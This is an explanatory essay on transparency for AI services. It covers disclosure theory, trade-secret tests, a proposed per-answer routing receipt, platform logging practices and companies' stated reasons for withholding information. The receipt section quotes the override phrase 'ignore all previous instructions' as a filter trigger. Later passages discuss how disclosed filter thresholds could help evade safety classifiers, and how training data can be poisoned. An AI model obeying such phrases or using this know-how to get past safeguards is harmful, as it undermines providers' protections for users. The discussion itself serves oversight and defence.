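# Transparency for AI services without full disclosure: what must be recorded and what may be withheld

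## What people ask to know about an AI service, and what a record is

An AI service is an AI model that a company (the provider) offers to users or developers over the internet, together with the filters, instructions, tools and servers around it. People outside the provider ask, for example, what data went into the model, how the provider tested it, which model answered a given question, and what changed last week. Providers answer some of these requests for transparency and refuse others, usually citing security or competition.

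*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) sets out seven definitions of transparency from different fields. In consumer policy, transparency means telling people in plain language what happens to their data, while for a scientist it can mean giving enough detail to repeat a result. The paper concludes that the people who demand transparency and the people who supply it often mean different things by the word.

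Full disclosure means publishing a system's inner details, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), filter thresholds, routing rules and training methods. A record is a statement, kept where others can consult it later, of what a service did, what changed in it or what someone found out about it. A provider can keep a good record without full disclosure if the record includes the consequential facts, meaning those that affect whether someone can rely on, reproduce, govern or challenge what the service did.

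### The parts of an AI service

Suppose a tenant types a question about a lost deposit into an advice website, whose developer rents a model from a provider. The website adds system instructions, which the tenant never sees and which might tell the model to answer only housing questions. It then sends the question and the instructions to the provider, along with a model name. That name may refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model, or it may be an alias, which the provider can switch to a different model.

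The provider's safety classifier, an automated filter, scores the text for risk. Routing software chooses which model handles the request, at what capacity level, with which tools and in which region. The model may call a tool such as web search, and the results are added to the text it works from. Another classifier may check the answer before it is sent. If the intended model fails, or a classifier bars it from answering, the service may pass the request to a different model, called a fallback. The order of these steps varies between services. The tenant sees only a few paragraphs of advice.

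A refusal may come from a filter, though people often assume it comes from the model. In a September 2026 account of how it prepared its model GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI described layers of protection: refusals trained into the model, system-level safety classifiers, and offline misuse detection. Users usually cannot tell from a refusal's wording which layer produced it.

The servers that run a model can also affect its answers. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. In August and September 2025, three bugs in this infrastructure made answers worse, according to InfoQ's (2025) summary of the company's explanation. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. A misconfiguration of TPU servers corrupted some output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and a compiler fault affected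 Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed so much between platforms that users' complaints pointed to no single cause. Customers could not have learned of these faults from the exact model version.

### Records before release, for each answer and after an incident

Before releasing a model, a provider writes down what it tested and decided. A safety framework is the company's standing policy on dangerous capabilities, with thresholds and corresponding safeguards. A system card reports one model's tests, limits and safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, begins by reporting that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

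OpenAI (2026) also lists dated changes to the system card for Astra, including a September 22 note that some alignment evaluations had new versions, with Astra's results on them in the appendix. Anyone citing the card can therefore say which version they read. But a card describes the model that the provider tested, and it contains no information about what happened to one tenant's question in November.

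That requires someone to keep a record of the individual answer, showing the model version, whether a fallback was used, and which tools ran. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes such a record, which it calls a "route receipt".

After a change or an incident, the provider may publish an explanation, as Anthropic did for its 2025 bugs. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, welcomed the detail and quoted Anthropic's remark that it does not typically share so much about its infrastructure. A provider can produce such a record only if it has noticed the problem, and where no law requires one, it also chooses how much to tell.

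### Who gets to see it

To publish a record is to show it to everyone, competitors and attackers included. A provider can also disclose it to a single reader, in confidence if need be. The difference is easy to lose in argument, because a good reason against publishing a fact is often no reason at all against showing it to an inspector. Tiered access is an arrangement that shows different amounts of the same record to different readers, according to what each has to decide:

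- A user decides whether to rely on an answer, and mostly needs to hear about anything out of the ordinary, such as a fallback.
- A developer or business customer decides whether to build on the service and whether last month's test results still hold. Dates and version names matter a great deal here.
- An affected person, for example someone whose loan application the service helped to reject, decides whether to challenge the outcome. This person may never have used the service and may not know that it played a part.
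- An auditor decides whether the provider's statements are true. That takes the evidence behind them, including what the public version leaves out.
- A regulator decides whether the provider has obeyed the law, and whether the law needs changing.

### Targeted transparency

The idea that disclosure should start from someone's decision is older than AI services. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studied eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen American and three international, on matters from company accounts to restaurant kitchens. It gave the name "targeted transparency" to rules that require companies or other bodies to publish standardised, comparable facts about particular products or practices for a public purpose. The term excludes cigarette warnings, which give advice without the facts behind it, and freedom of information laws, which open up government in general and are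 not aimed at a specific choice.

Every such policy, on their account, needs a specific purpose, a list of who must disclose, a defined scope, a set format and vehicle, and enforcement. It then works as a cycle in which the company discloses information, people understand it and choose differently, and the company notices the changed choices and improves its product. The cycle can fail at any step. For example, shoppers who read a nutrition label meant to reduce heart disease may switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, so the label changes their behaviour without reducing heart disease.

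Fung and colleagues found that people use new information when it serves a goal they already have, fits the way they already make choices, and is something they can understand. Los Angeles restaurants post a hygiene grade of A, B or C at the entrance, where diners decide whether to go in. Safety sheets for workplace chemicals work much less well. One study found that workers understood only about 60 percent of the contents, and even a worker who understands everything may be unable to act on it for lack of another job. Of the eight policies they compared in detail, only restaurant grades and corporate financial reports had become firmly established in the decisions of both readers and disclosers. Financial reports are hard to read, and they became established largely because brokers and analysts interpret them for others. System cards will probably need people to interpret them too.

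*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) applies the same approach to AI companies. Allison-Hope and Wallace have both worked on corporate sustainability reporting for decades. They also have a stake in the recommendations the article discusses, because Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which published them in draft, and Allison-Hope has the organisation as a client. Their list of readers suits corporate reports: investors, governments, civil society groups and researchers. One report will not serve all of these readers, because investors allocate capital, governments make and enforce policy, civil society groups advocate for the people a company affects, and researchers plan safety work.

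Allison-Hope and Wallace use the accounting test of materiality to decide what goes into each report. A fact is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. A benchmark score may be material to a researcher but not to an investor, who may care more about which board member is responsible for risk. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want reports to be comparable, consistent, timely, clear and accurate. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard had similarly asked for AI documentation that is comparable, legible, actionable and robust over time. Timeliness may be the hardest of these standards for an AI service to meet. A yearly report is soon enough for many investors, but a developer whose model alias switched to a different version overnight needs to know that morning.

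Even well-designed disclosure rules do little unless someone checks what is reported. American factories have to report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they release, but the law let them choose among estimating techniques and set up no systematic audit. Some changes of technique produced sudden drops in reported pollution that did not necessarily reflect real reductions. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, see similar weaknesses in laws on AI training data. A developer may truthfully state, as California requires, that its data include personal information, but this doesn't tell a person whether their own web page is included. For that, they would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a yes-or-no answer about one document. Outsiders also can't easily check the developer's statement by questioning the model, since a model can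 memorise a text without reproducing it on request.

### Publishing everything, or leaving it to the company

Some critics want much more than selected facts. Marcus (2024), a cognitive scientist, argues that the public needs to know what goes into AI systems to understand their biases, risks and use of other people's work. He argues that the public also needs to know how companies test them. Tech Policy Press quotes Marcus asking for scientists to have access to the models as well. It also quotes Christina Montgomery, IBM's privacy chief, defining transparency as disclosure of the training data, the model and its performance.

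Taken to its conclusion, this becomes a serious case for full disclosure. Whoever selects the facts that count can leave out the embarrassing ones. No one knows beforehand which detail will explain a failure; before August 2025, few of Anthropic's customers would have thought to ask about a compiler. Outside scientists may also find faults that the provider missed or did not want to look for. But Mei and colleagues point out that too much information can overload readers and even lower their trust, and that knowing how a system works can help people attack it.

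The opposite view is that companies should decide what to disclose. They have reasons to inform people even without a law, since customers and investors ask questions, rivals may be more open, and silence about a risk can lead to a lawsuit. Each company also knows its own system best and can change the format of its disclosures as the technology changes. Shen and colleagues cite Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who hold that most people find the mass of compulsory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. Anthropic's explanation of its bugs is decent evidence for this view, because the company shared technical detail that it normally withholds.

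Voluntary explanations of incidents are weaker evidence than they look, since nobody outside can count the incidents that providers chose not to explain. Fung and colleagues judge that what firms volunteer is often too little, and too poor in quality, for the public to make informed decisions. They also see problems with mandatory disclosure. A later chapter of their book, *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (2009 online edition), describes how disclosure rules decay once the scandal that produced them has faded. The burden falls on a few companies with every reason to lobby, while the benefits are spread thinly over many users. In their view, this kind of politics never produces full disclosure, only partial disclosure that may or may not be useful to the public.

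### Redaction and the trade-secret tests

A partial record is easier to trust when its gaps are visible. Redaction means removing part of a record before others see it, ideally marking the place and giving a reason. Fung and colleagues reproduce an example, a 2001 DuPont safety sheet for a Teflon product. For one ingredient, the sheet gives a general name, fluorinated polyurethane, and its share of the product, 3 to 5 percent. In place of the standard chemical identifier, it gives a number from New Jersey's trade secret registry. A worker can see that something is missing, roughly what it is, and on what grounds DuPont left it out.

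"Trade secret" has a legal definition, and a company's claim alone does not meet it. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, lists actual secrecy as a separate element, and under it a novel compilation of public facts can qualify. The chapter *Subject matter and scope* of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive sets much the same conditions: secrecy, commercial value that comes from the secrecy, and reasonable steps to preserve it.

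Under both laws, whether information is secret depends on what people in the trade know. (Until 2016 the American test referred to "the public".) A technique that every competing laboratory knows is therefore not a trade secret, even if no customer has heard of it. American law also treats reverse engineering as a proper means of obtaining information, which weakens the claim to anything a rival could readily work out by sending the service test questions. A filter's exact threshold would probably qualify as a trade secret, because the provider guards it and a competitor could use it. The fact that one tenant's question went to a fallback model is much less likely to qualify, because it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from it.

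A company may have to disclose information even if it qualifies as a trade secret. The European trade secrets directive leaves in force any rule that requires such disclosure, to the public or to the authorities, for reasons of public interest.

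## A proposed receipt for each AI answer

In May 2026 Vincent Schmalbach, an independent researcher, proposed that AI services produce a short record with every answer. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* argues that a demand to "publish everything" will fail because providers have legitimate reasons to protect their safety systems, infrastructure and cost-cutting methods. Schmalbach thinks providers could meet a narrower demand for a usable record of the consequential facts about how the service handled a request. He compares this record to a shop receipt, which lists what the customer bought, when, on what terms and at what price, but leaves out the shop's supply chain, pricing algorithm and staff schedule.

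### Why a model's name is not enough

The paper begins with an engineer whose company has built a product on a rented model. A customer has reported a wrong answer, for example a contract summary that omits an exception. The engineer's log has the prompt, the answer, the number of tokens (the pieces of text providers bill by) and perhaps a model name. It doesn't show whether that name was an alias that had switched to a new version since the last tests, whether a fallback produced the answer, or whether the model consulted any documents.

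Two requests under the same name can differ in other ways. OpenAI sells priority processing, but if a customer's traffic rises too quickly, it moves some of those requests to standard capacity. Several providers let developers set how much computation a model uses for reasoning. Customers who use Google's global endpoint cannot control which region processes their requests. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers, can switch to another model when the first is down, has reached its rate limit or refuses on content grounds.

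Providers route requests in these ways to save money and to keep services running at busy times. The router does not always choose the best model. Schmalbach cites a 2026 benchmark, LLMRouterBench, in which many routing methods performed about equally well. Several recent methods in the benchmark, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

### What the receipt contains

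The receipt is meant to record only the consequential facts about how a request was routed, which can matter even when the answer is correct. If a customer's contract requires processing inside an agreed data zone and the service used another, the customer has a problem even if the answer is good. A high benchmark score is of little use to other researchers if it came from a model alias that now points to a different model.

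The same fact can matter for one request and be irrelevant to the next; nobody needs to know the capacity level behind a joke. But a provider usually can't tell what an answer will be used for when it writes the log. Schmalbach therefore sets a minimum list for every request, in the form of a template that software can check automatically. Four of the ten required fields simply identify the record: the version of the format (`schema_version`), a number for the receipt (`receipt_id`), a number for the request (`request_id`) and the time (`served_at`). The other six describe the route:

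- `model_identifier_type` shows whether the developer asked for a fixed version, a moving alias or a router that picks the model.
- `fallback` shows whether a fallback occurred. It can also name the two models and give a reason, such as a rate limit, a provider error or a refusal by a content filter.
- `safety` shows whether a safety system intervened, with room for a broad category and the visible result, for instance that it blocked, masked or rewrote something.
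- `region_class` distinguishes a region the user selected from a wider data zone, a global endpoint or the provider's default.
- `completion_status` separates a complete answer from one that a length limit, tool error or safety block cut short.
- `redactions` lists what the provider has hidden.

Providers can add optional fields if they collect the data. `requested_model` and `resolved_model` give the model name the developer requested and the version that answered. `service_tier` and `effort` compare the capacity and computation requested with what the service provided. `tools` lists the kinds of tools the model used and how often it used them, and `context` shows whether the service cut the input to fit. `provider_chain` lists each company that handled the request, for administrators and auditors. `retention_class` shows how long to keep the receipt.

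Oddly, the model names are optional, so a provider can issue a valid receipt that shows the developer used a moving alias but omits the version it pointed to. Schmalbach also wants receipts to include negative facts, such as "no web search", because they let an engineer rule out a possible cause. But the `tools` field is optional too, and an engineer can't tell from a receipt without it whether any tools were used. Since almost every descriptive field accepts "unknown", a provider could write "unknown" in all of those fields and still pass the automatic check, though customers would at least see how little the provider was recording.

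### What it leaves out

*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* excludes four kinds of information from the receipt. The first is hidden reasoning, the working text that a model produces before its answer. A receipt can show that the developer requested high effort and that the model finished or ran out of budget, without including any of this text. The second is routing logic, such as scoring formulas and rankings of providers. A receipt can give a rate limit as the reason for a fallback and omit the limit itself.

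The receipt also omits safety details that would help someone evade a filter. It can list the category "sensitive-data masking" but not explain how to avoid the mask. Finally, it omits the layout of the infrastructure, so it can describe a switch away from a failed provider as a "capacity fallback" without naming the provider.

These lines are sensible for most requests, but the last one can leave infrastructure faults unrecorded. None of the ten required fields would have pointed to the compiler fault that made some of Anthropic's answers worse in 2025. As a partial remedy, some services already return a `system_fingerprint`, an opaque code that customers can use to notice changes in the software and servers behind a model. Microsoft tells developers to watch it because the same request may produce different answers even with the same settings. The code reveals almost nothing to a competitor.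 Schmalbach's format has no standard field for it, but a provider could put one in the space for its own additions.

### The redactions field

When a provider hides a field, it must list that field under `redactions` and choose one of seven reasons: privacy, security, safety, trade secret, contract, "not collected" or "not applicable". The entry can also name the readers who may still see the field. Schmalbach makes the list compulsory because a blank could mean that the provider withheld the fact, never collected it, or had nothing to report.

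OpenAI's developer documentation contains an example of such a blank. The company restricts some cybersecurity work to approved access programs. If a request does not name a program and the customer is not authorised for the restricted one, some models fall back to standard access. The access program field in the response then holds an empty value, `null`, instead of the word "standard". A developer who has read the documentation can work out what happened, but one who finds the response in an old log may think data is missing.

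The list of reasons is useful mainly because it separates "secret" from "not collected". A customer can contest a claim of secrecy, but can only ask the provider to start collecting a fact it never collected. However, the reasons are only labels. The hidden chemical on the DuPont safety sheet at least had a number in a state registry, but a provider that writes `trade_secret` in a receipt has registered nothing and has not shown that the fact meets the legal definition. The automatic check is also looser than the paper's text, because a provider can enter "redacted" in a field, leave the list of redactions empty, and pass.

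### Four readers and three tiers

Schmalbach designs the receipt for four kinds of reader. End users see short labels, such as "search used" or "fallback occurred", which they can expand or ignore. Developers see the request number, the version or class of model that answered, the kinds of tool used, whether the answer was complete, and a broad reason for any fallback or safety action. An administrator at a company that buys the service mostly needs summary information, such as the weekly fallback rate, changes in capacity level, and signs that someone is probing the filters. Auditors get the fullest version, including the reasoning behind each redaction and the fields hidden from other readers. They can examine the most sensitive parts in a controlled setting.

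A single receipt serves all its readers through three tiers of disclosure. The public tier has the labels, the operational tier has the facts needed for debugging and administration, and the audit tier has the most complete record.

A sample response in OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* shows why the tiers matter. It reports that a filter blocked a request and includes the phrase that triggered the filter, "ignore all previous instructions". Developers who set up the filter need to see this phrase to fix false alarms. If their application passed it on to users, an attacker would learn which phrase to reword. Tangle's *Routing Trace*, the documentation of another gateway, describes a simple version of tiers already in use. Every response carries a short trace of which providers the gateway tried, with error messages removed and some names made generic, and a fuller trace is available separately.

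The four readers do not include people affected by someone else's use of the service, such as the rejected loan applicant. In that case the end user is the bank's employee, and the applicant has no access to the developer's logs. Under this design, the applicant would depend on the bank to pass on the receipt.

### The Northstar example

The paper tries out the format on Northstar, a fictional company that sells software that summarises contracts. Its product searches a customer's uploaded documents, extracts the obligations and exceptions, and writes a memo for a lawyer to review. Northstar tested the product with an alias, `contract-pro-latest`, and was satisfied. It turned on priority processing, document search and fallback, and left web search off to keep the summaries close to the customer's documents.

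After two months without trouble, a memo presents a promise to cover another party's losses (an indemnity) as unconditional. The contract contains an exception, which the memo has missed. Northstar's ordinary logs leave at least nine possible explanations. With a receipt, the engineers can sort through them:

| Possible cause | What the receipt shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Priority route failed and another model answered | No fallback; priority requested and received | Ruled out |
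| A fallback model had room for less text | No fallback; the service did not cut the input | Ruled out |
| The model ran out of budget before the exception | Reasoning effort completed; answer complete | Ruled out |
| The alias had moved to a new version | A moving alias, which pointed to the version of 18 April | Open, and easy to test |
| The search missed the clause | Four passages from the contract, listed by number | Open until someone reads them |
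| The search returned company policy instead of the right clause | Two policy passages alongside the four from the contract | Open until someone reads them |
| The prompt was badly written | Nothing | Open |
| The customer uploaded a damaged file | Nothing directly | Open |
| The fault was there during testing | Nothing | Open |

The receipt also shows that no safety system intervened. The engineers can now look for the exception in the retrieved passages, starting with number 41, and then rerun the request on the older version with the same passages. In the story, Northstar had tested the 2 March version, and the April version condenses exceptions more heavily. Northstar can fix the product by always requesting the same version, adding a test for indemnity exceptions, or extracting exceptions in a separate step.

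The receipt helps here, but it doesn't solve the case alone. The date of the tested version comes from Northstar's own testing records. If the company had tested under the alias and kept no receipts, it would know that the April version answered the customer but not which version had passed the tests. The rerun also depends on the provider still offering the March version. The paper's sample receipt lacks five of the ten required fields, including `redactions`, so the example doesn't show how an investigation would go if the provider had hidden something. A more demanding example would redact the passage numbers or the version name and show how far the engineers could still get.

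A second incident at Northstar shows the value of examining many receipts together. Customers complain that summaries are slow and inconsistent. The receipts show that some requests drop to standard capacity during busy periods and others go to a smaller model when the preferred one is unavailable. Northstar turns fallback off for its regulated customers and keeps it, with a warning, for less important work. Schmalbach wants providers to sell something close to this, a service where customers set limits on the route and receipts show whether those limits were kept.

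Both incidents are invented, and a writer can always invent a fault that the format will catch. The paper also cites a real event, OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025, but by the paper's own account, a missing receipt did not cause that failure.

### What platforms already record

Schmalbach also read the public documentation of eight platforms, as of 29 April 2026, to see how much of a receipt they already produced. All eight provided parts of one, but not a complete record that a customer could take away with the answer.

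| Platform | Fragments in the documentation | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Capacity level, web searches, citations, data-location settings | Separate record of the version behind an alias; broad fallback record |
| Anthropic API | Capacity level, web searches, citations, usage counts | General record of the exact version; full fallback path |
| Amazon Bedrock | Capacity level; model chosen by its prompt router | Record of tool searches; region of each request |
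| Google Vertex AI and Gemini | Stable and latest model names, computation budget, routing settings | Record of the route that served the request |
| Microsoft Foundry | Notices of model retirement; router modes | Route record for each answer |
| OpenRouter | Routing and fallback settings; model used after a fallback | Record of tool searches; single combined receipt |
| vLLM | Settings and logs visible to the operator | Portable receipt for each answer |
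| SGLang | Settings and performance measurements visible to the operator | Portable receipt for each answer |

vLLM and SGLang are open-source programs with which organisations run models on their own servers, so there the operator would have to write the receipts. For all eight, the survey covers documentation only. A platform may record something it doesn't document, or document a field that fails in practice, and Schmalbach sent no requests to find out.

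Some of the gaps have since narrowed. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an optional feature, still in beta in November 2026, that retries a request on another model when a safety classifier declines it. The response names both models and usually gives the broad category of the refusal, such as cybersecurity. A separate list shows every attempt. Anthropic does not publish the full table of which model takes over in which case. This closely matches Schmalbach's division, since the customer learns how one request was routed while the routing rules stay private.

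After one fallback in a longer conversation, the service may send later messages straight to the second model for about an hour. Those answers carry no fallback notice because no model has declined anything, so a developer has to spot the switch from the list of attempts and the model name. Schmalbach's format doesn't settle this case either, because a provider could defend recording "none" or "occurred" for the later messages.

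OpenRouter now documents something closer to a full receipt. It includes the model name the developer requested, the routing strategy, the region, the providers considered, each attempt, and any filter, tool or text compression that altered the request. In one sample, compression reduced 42 messages to 30, a detail that could help an engineer trace a missing clause. The record is off by default, and OpenRouter never includes it with answers from the cache (stored copies of earlier responses) or with errors whose cause it hides. The record doesn't list redactions, so a reader can't always distinguish a hidden step from one that never ran. In June 2026 the company called the format experimental and warned that fields could change without notice. In a July copy of its documentation, the company omits that label and says existing fields will stay stable.

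What a customer can record may also depend on where they buy the model. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, can use Anthropic's fallback feature and records which model produced each answer. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, this option works only through Anthropic's own service. Inspect ignores it and gives a warning when the same models run on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's platforms. AWS does return the category of a refusal and a short explanation for at least one Claude model on its Bedrock platform.

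### Comparison with OpenTelemetry

Many companies already log their software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for logs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what to record about a call to an AI model, including the model requested, the model that responded, the reason the output stopped and the number of tokens. Separate entries cover document searches and tool use. A supplement, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations*, adds the capacity levels requested and received, and the system fingerprint.

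This covers a good part of Schmalbach's receipt and goes further on the fingerprint. The missing facts are ones that providers might prefer not to disclose. In November 2026, the general list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* had no field for a fallback, a safety action, a class of region or a redaction.

Schmalbach replies that operators use OpenTelemetry to trace faults in their own systems, while a receipt is a small, redacted document that a company can show to a user or keep for an audit without revealing the whole trace. That is a fair reason to have both, but the two overlap a lot for developers. Developers might get most of the benefit sooner by adding four fields to a format their tools already support than by adopting a new one. OpenTelemetry's format isn't settled either. The project set up a separate home for its AI conventions in May 2026, and TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway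 for AI models, still warns its customers that the field names may change.

### Objections to the proposal

The evidence for the proposal is thin, as the paper acknowledges. It is a position paper by one person, who also maintains the website that hosts the format, and it contains no measurements of how often aliases move, fallbacks occur or requests change region. Until someone tests them, the ten fields are an informed guess about what investigators need. Schmalbach suggests some modest experiments. Researchers could send the same few prompts to moving aliases over several months and log each change of version. Where a provider's terms allow it, they could cause errors on purpose and check whether the customer can see the resulting fallback. They could also review public incidents and judge whether a receipt would have made each one easier to explain.

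Receipts would also take engineering work. A provider would need storage, access controls, deletion rules, screens that users can understand, and staff who can answer questions about the receipts. Schmalbach answers that much of the data already exists and that providers would mainly be combining it. The paper's demonstration only partly supports this. It maps five existing features onto the receipt, of which three cover the capacity level at different companies and the other two cover web search and fallback. It includes no existing source for safety actions or cuts to the input, which may be harder to report consistently.

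Another risk is that a provider could produce a lot of data, still route requests badly, and cite the data as proof of good conduct. Schmalbach concedes that a receipt can't make a bad route good, but argues that it changes who can see and contest a routing decision. That is true for developers with the time and skill to read the fields. Ordinary users may get as little from the fields as factory workers got from chemical safety sheets, so the proposal gives users only a few labels. It is unknown whether even those labels would help people judge an answer. The research Schmalbach cites on when people rightly accept AI advice concerns explanations of the advice, not notices that a fallback occurred.

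A more complete receipt can reveal more private information. It does not need to contain the prompt or the answer, but times, document references and safety categories can still reveal a good deal. For example, a record that a named employee triggered a filter for biological risks could harm that person, even if the filter was wrong. Schmalbach's format lets providers hide fields for privacy and label how long they will keep a receipt, but the paper does not settle how long that should be. OpenTelemetry recommends leaving prompts, instructions and answers out of its logs by default. It suggests that companies that need this text consider storing it elsewhere, under separate access controls, with only a reference in the log.

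The hardest problem is that the provider writes its own receipt. Schmalbach tests the design against curiosity, attempts to game the system, competition and regulatory review, but not against a provider that enters false information. The format has no signature, and it gives customers no way to confirm that the version named in the receipt is the one that ran. A signature would prove who issued the receipt and that nobody had altered it since, but a provider can sign a false statement. An honest provider can also issue an incorrect receipt. If a fault in the routing software sends a request to the wrong place, a receipt from the same software may list the intended route.

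A customer's own logs can't confirm which model answered, because the model name in them usually comes from the provider's response. Gateways have a similar limit. OpenRouter, for example, can report the capacity level it requested, but it relies on the provider's response to determine the level that applied and the price. Researchers can test from outside which model a service is running, but their methods work on samples of requests and can't confirm an individual receipt.

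The paper's best answer is an auditor who would see the full receipt and the reasons for its gaps. An auditor with access to the provider's internal logs could check the receipt against them and catch errors and lies. The proposal does not specify who appoints the auditor, who pays, or what happens if the provider refuses access. Even without an audit, a receipt that reads "fallback: none" gives the customer a specific written statement that a bill, a leaked log or a court order may later show to be false.

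## The reasons companies give for withholding information

In Schmalbach's receipt, a provider can explain a hidden field by writing only "security" or "trade secret" beside it. Companies gave longer explanations in their answers to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), which scored 13 AI companies on the same 100 questions. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published the answers, including the refusals.

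### The index and its results

A foundation model is a large, general model that people adapt to many uses. The index, first published in 2023, scores how much each developer tells the public about its main model. A developer earns one point or none on each question. Thirty-four questions cover what goes into a model, including data, chips and money. Thirty cover the model itself, its tests and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

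Many of the questions ask only for rough answers. For example, a company only has to name its five largest sources of each kind of data, and can give the amount of computation used in training to one significant figure. On some questions, it also earns the point by stating that it lacks the information or that a contract forbids disclosure. Schmalbach's "not collected" and "contract" labels serve much the same purpose.

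Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven, including Google, OpenAI and IBM, wrote their own reports. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled answers from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every answer. The companies could then object or add information, and scores rose by almost ten points on average. A high score therefore partly reflects how much work a company put into its reply.

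The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, and all three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. On average, companies earned 69% of the points for their rules on acceptable use, but only 26% for computation and 15% for the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages.

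The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures are hard to compare because only nine questions stayed the same, several became stricter, and fewer companies wrote their own reports. Individual answers are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google issued its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Partnership on AI's 2026 review of 13 organisations likewise found that public information on the models' impacts was scattered and incomplete.

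### What companies wrote when they refused

OpenAI mostly gave no reason. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the answer to many questions about data and computing is "Not disclosed". In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a recurring answer is that the information is proprietary and that Anthropic withholds it to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. Wan and colleagues found this justification on 27 of the 100 questions. Anthropic uses it to withhold both the techniques it uses to process its data and the purpose of each processing step, though a rival would presumably learn much more from the techniques.

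Google acknowledged withholding information on 30 questions. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* is the most useful of the three because Google tied many of its reasons to particular facts about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the researchers asked for | Google's reason for withholding it |
|---|---|
| Public datasets, data from users, newly written data, outside access to the data | Attackers could poison the training data, reconstruct it or attack people's privacy |
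| Computation used to train and run the model | Competitors could work out Google's approach, and attackers could reverse-engineer the model |
| Energy, carbon and water used in training | No standard method of measurement |
| Total cost | Competitors would learn about research spending and product plans |
| Code and prompts for repeating tests of its safeguards | Safety and security |
| Amount of use through each sales channel | The products are too different for a single measure |
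| Data size, languages, training time, system instructions, numerical precision | None given |

Companies may also have unstated reasons. Wan and colleagues point to the copyright lawsuits against AI developers, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A company facing such a lawsuit has a motive to hide its data sources whether or not anyone might poison them. Some companies declined to take part in the index. One replied that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses.

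An outsider can't tell which motive led a company to withhold a fact, but can still check whether the stated reason applies to that fact. The outsider can ask what someone could do with the fact, whether a less detailed statement would serve the reader just as well, and whether the people who might misuse the fact already know it.

### Training data

Data poisoning means planting material where a developer will collect it, so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Google's concern is reasonable for sources that strangers can edit. A detailed list of sites, with the weight of each in the training mix, would show attackers where planted text would affect the model most. The list would remain useful to them after the model's release, since the next model will probably use many of the same sites.

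Some of this information is already public, however. Google and Anthropic both name the crawlers they use to collect web pages and let site owners block them. Both also acknowledge that site owners can see the crawlers' visits. Disclosing that a company crawls the web or uses a well-known public dataset therefore gives an attacker little new information.

Google also gave its usual answer about poisoning and privacy attacks when the researchers asked whether any independent third party had direct access to the training data. The poisoning argument doesn't apply here, because an auditor's name wouldn't show anyone which web page to edit. Naming the auditor might make it a target for thieves, but Google could have answered yes or no without giving a name.

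Many readers would need only percentages. The index's sample answers give the share of each language and of each kind of source, such as code, news and social media. Those figures would help a company that wants to sell a Spanish-language product, but would be of very little use to someone trying to poison the training data.

A statement can also be too general to be useful. Anthropic's online Transparency Hub describes the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as a proprietary mix of public internet information, public and private datasets, and other sources such as model-generated text. That description would fit most large models, so it can't help a buyer choose between them.

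Percentages don't help an author who wants to know whether a model was trained on their book. Shen and colleagues proposed giving a yes-or-no answer about a single document, which would help the author and wouldn't require a published list. In its challenge to California's training-data law, xAI has raised the separate question of whether such facts are legally protected as trade secrets.

### Safety filters and their thresholds

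A service typically blocks a request when the safety classifier's risk score is above a threshold. Companies have a strong case for keeping the exact threshold and the classifier secret, because either would help someone trying to get a harmful request answered and would be of little use to most other people. A customer whose harmless request is blocked would learn nothing from a score on the provider's internal scale, but does need to know that a filter blocked it, what broad category the filter chose, and how to complain.

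People can learn something about a filter's threshold by sending it requests, so withholding the threshold doesn't keep it completely secret. But a provider can notice suspicious requests and suspend the account. If it published the threshold, it couldn't tell who had read it.

To judge how well the safeguards work, buyers and researchers need to know how often a filter misses harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones. Few companies publish figures like these. For the related case of safeguards trained into the model itself, Wan and colleagues found that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published results showing the safeguards' effect.

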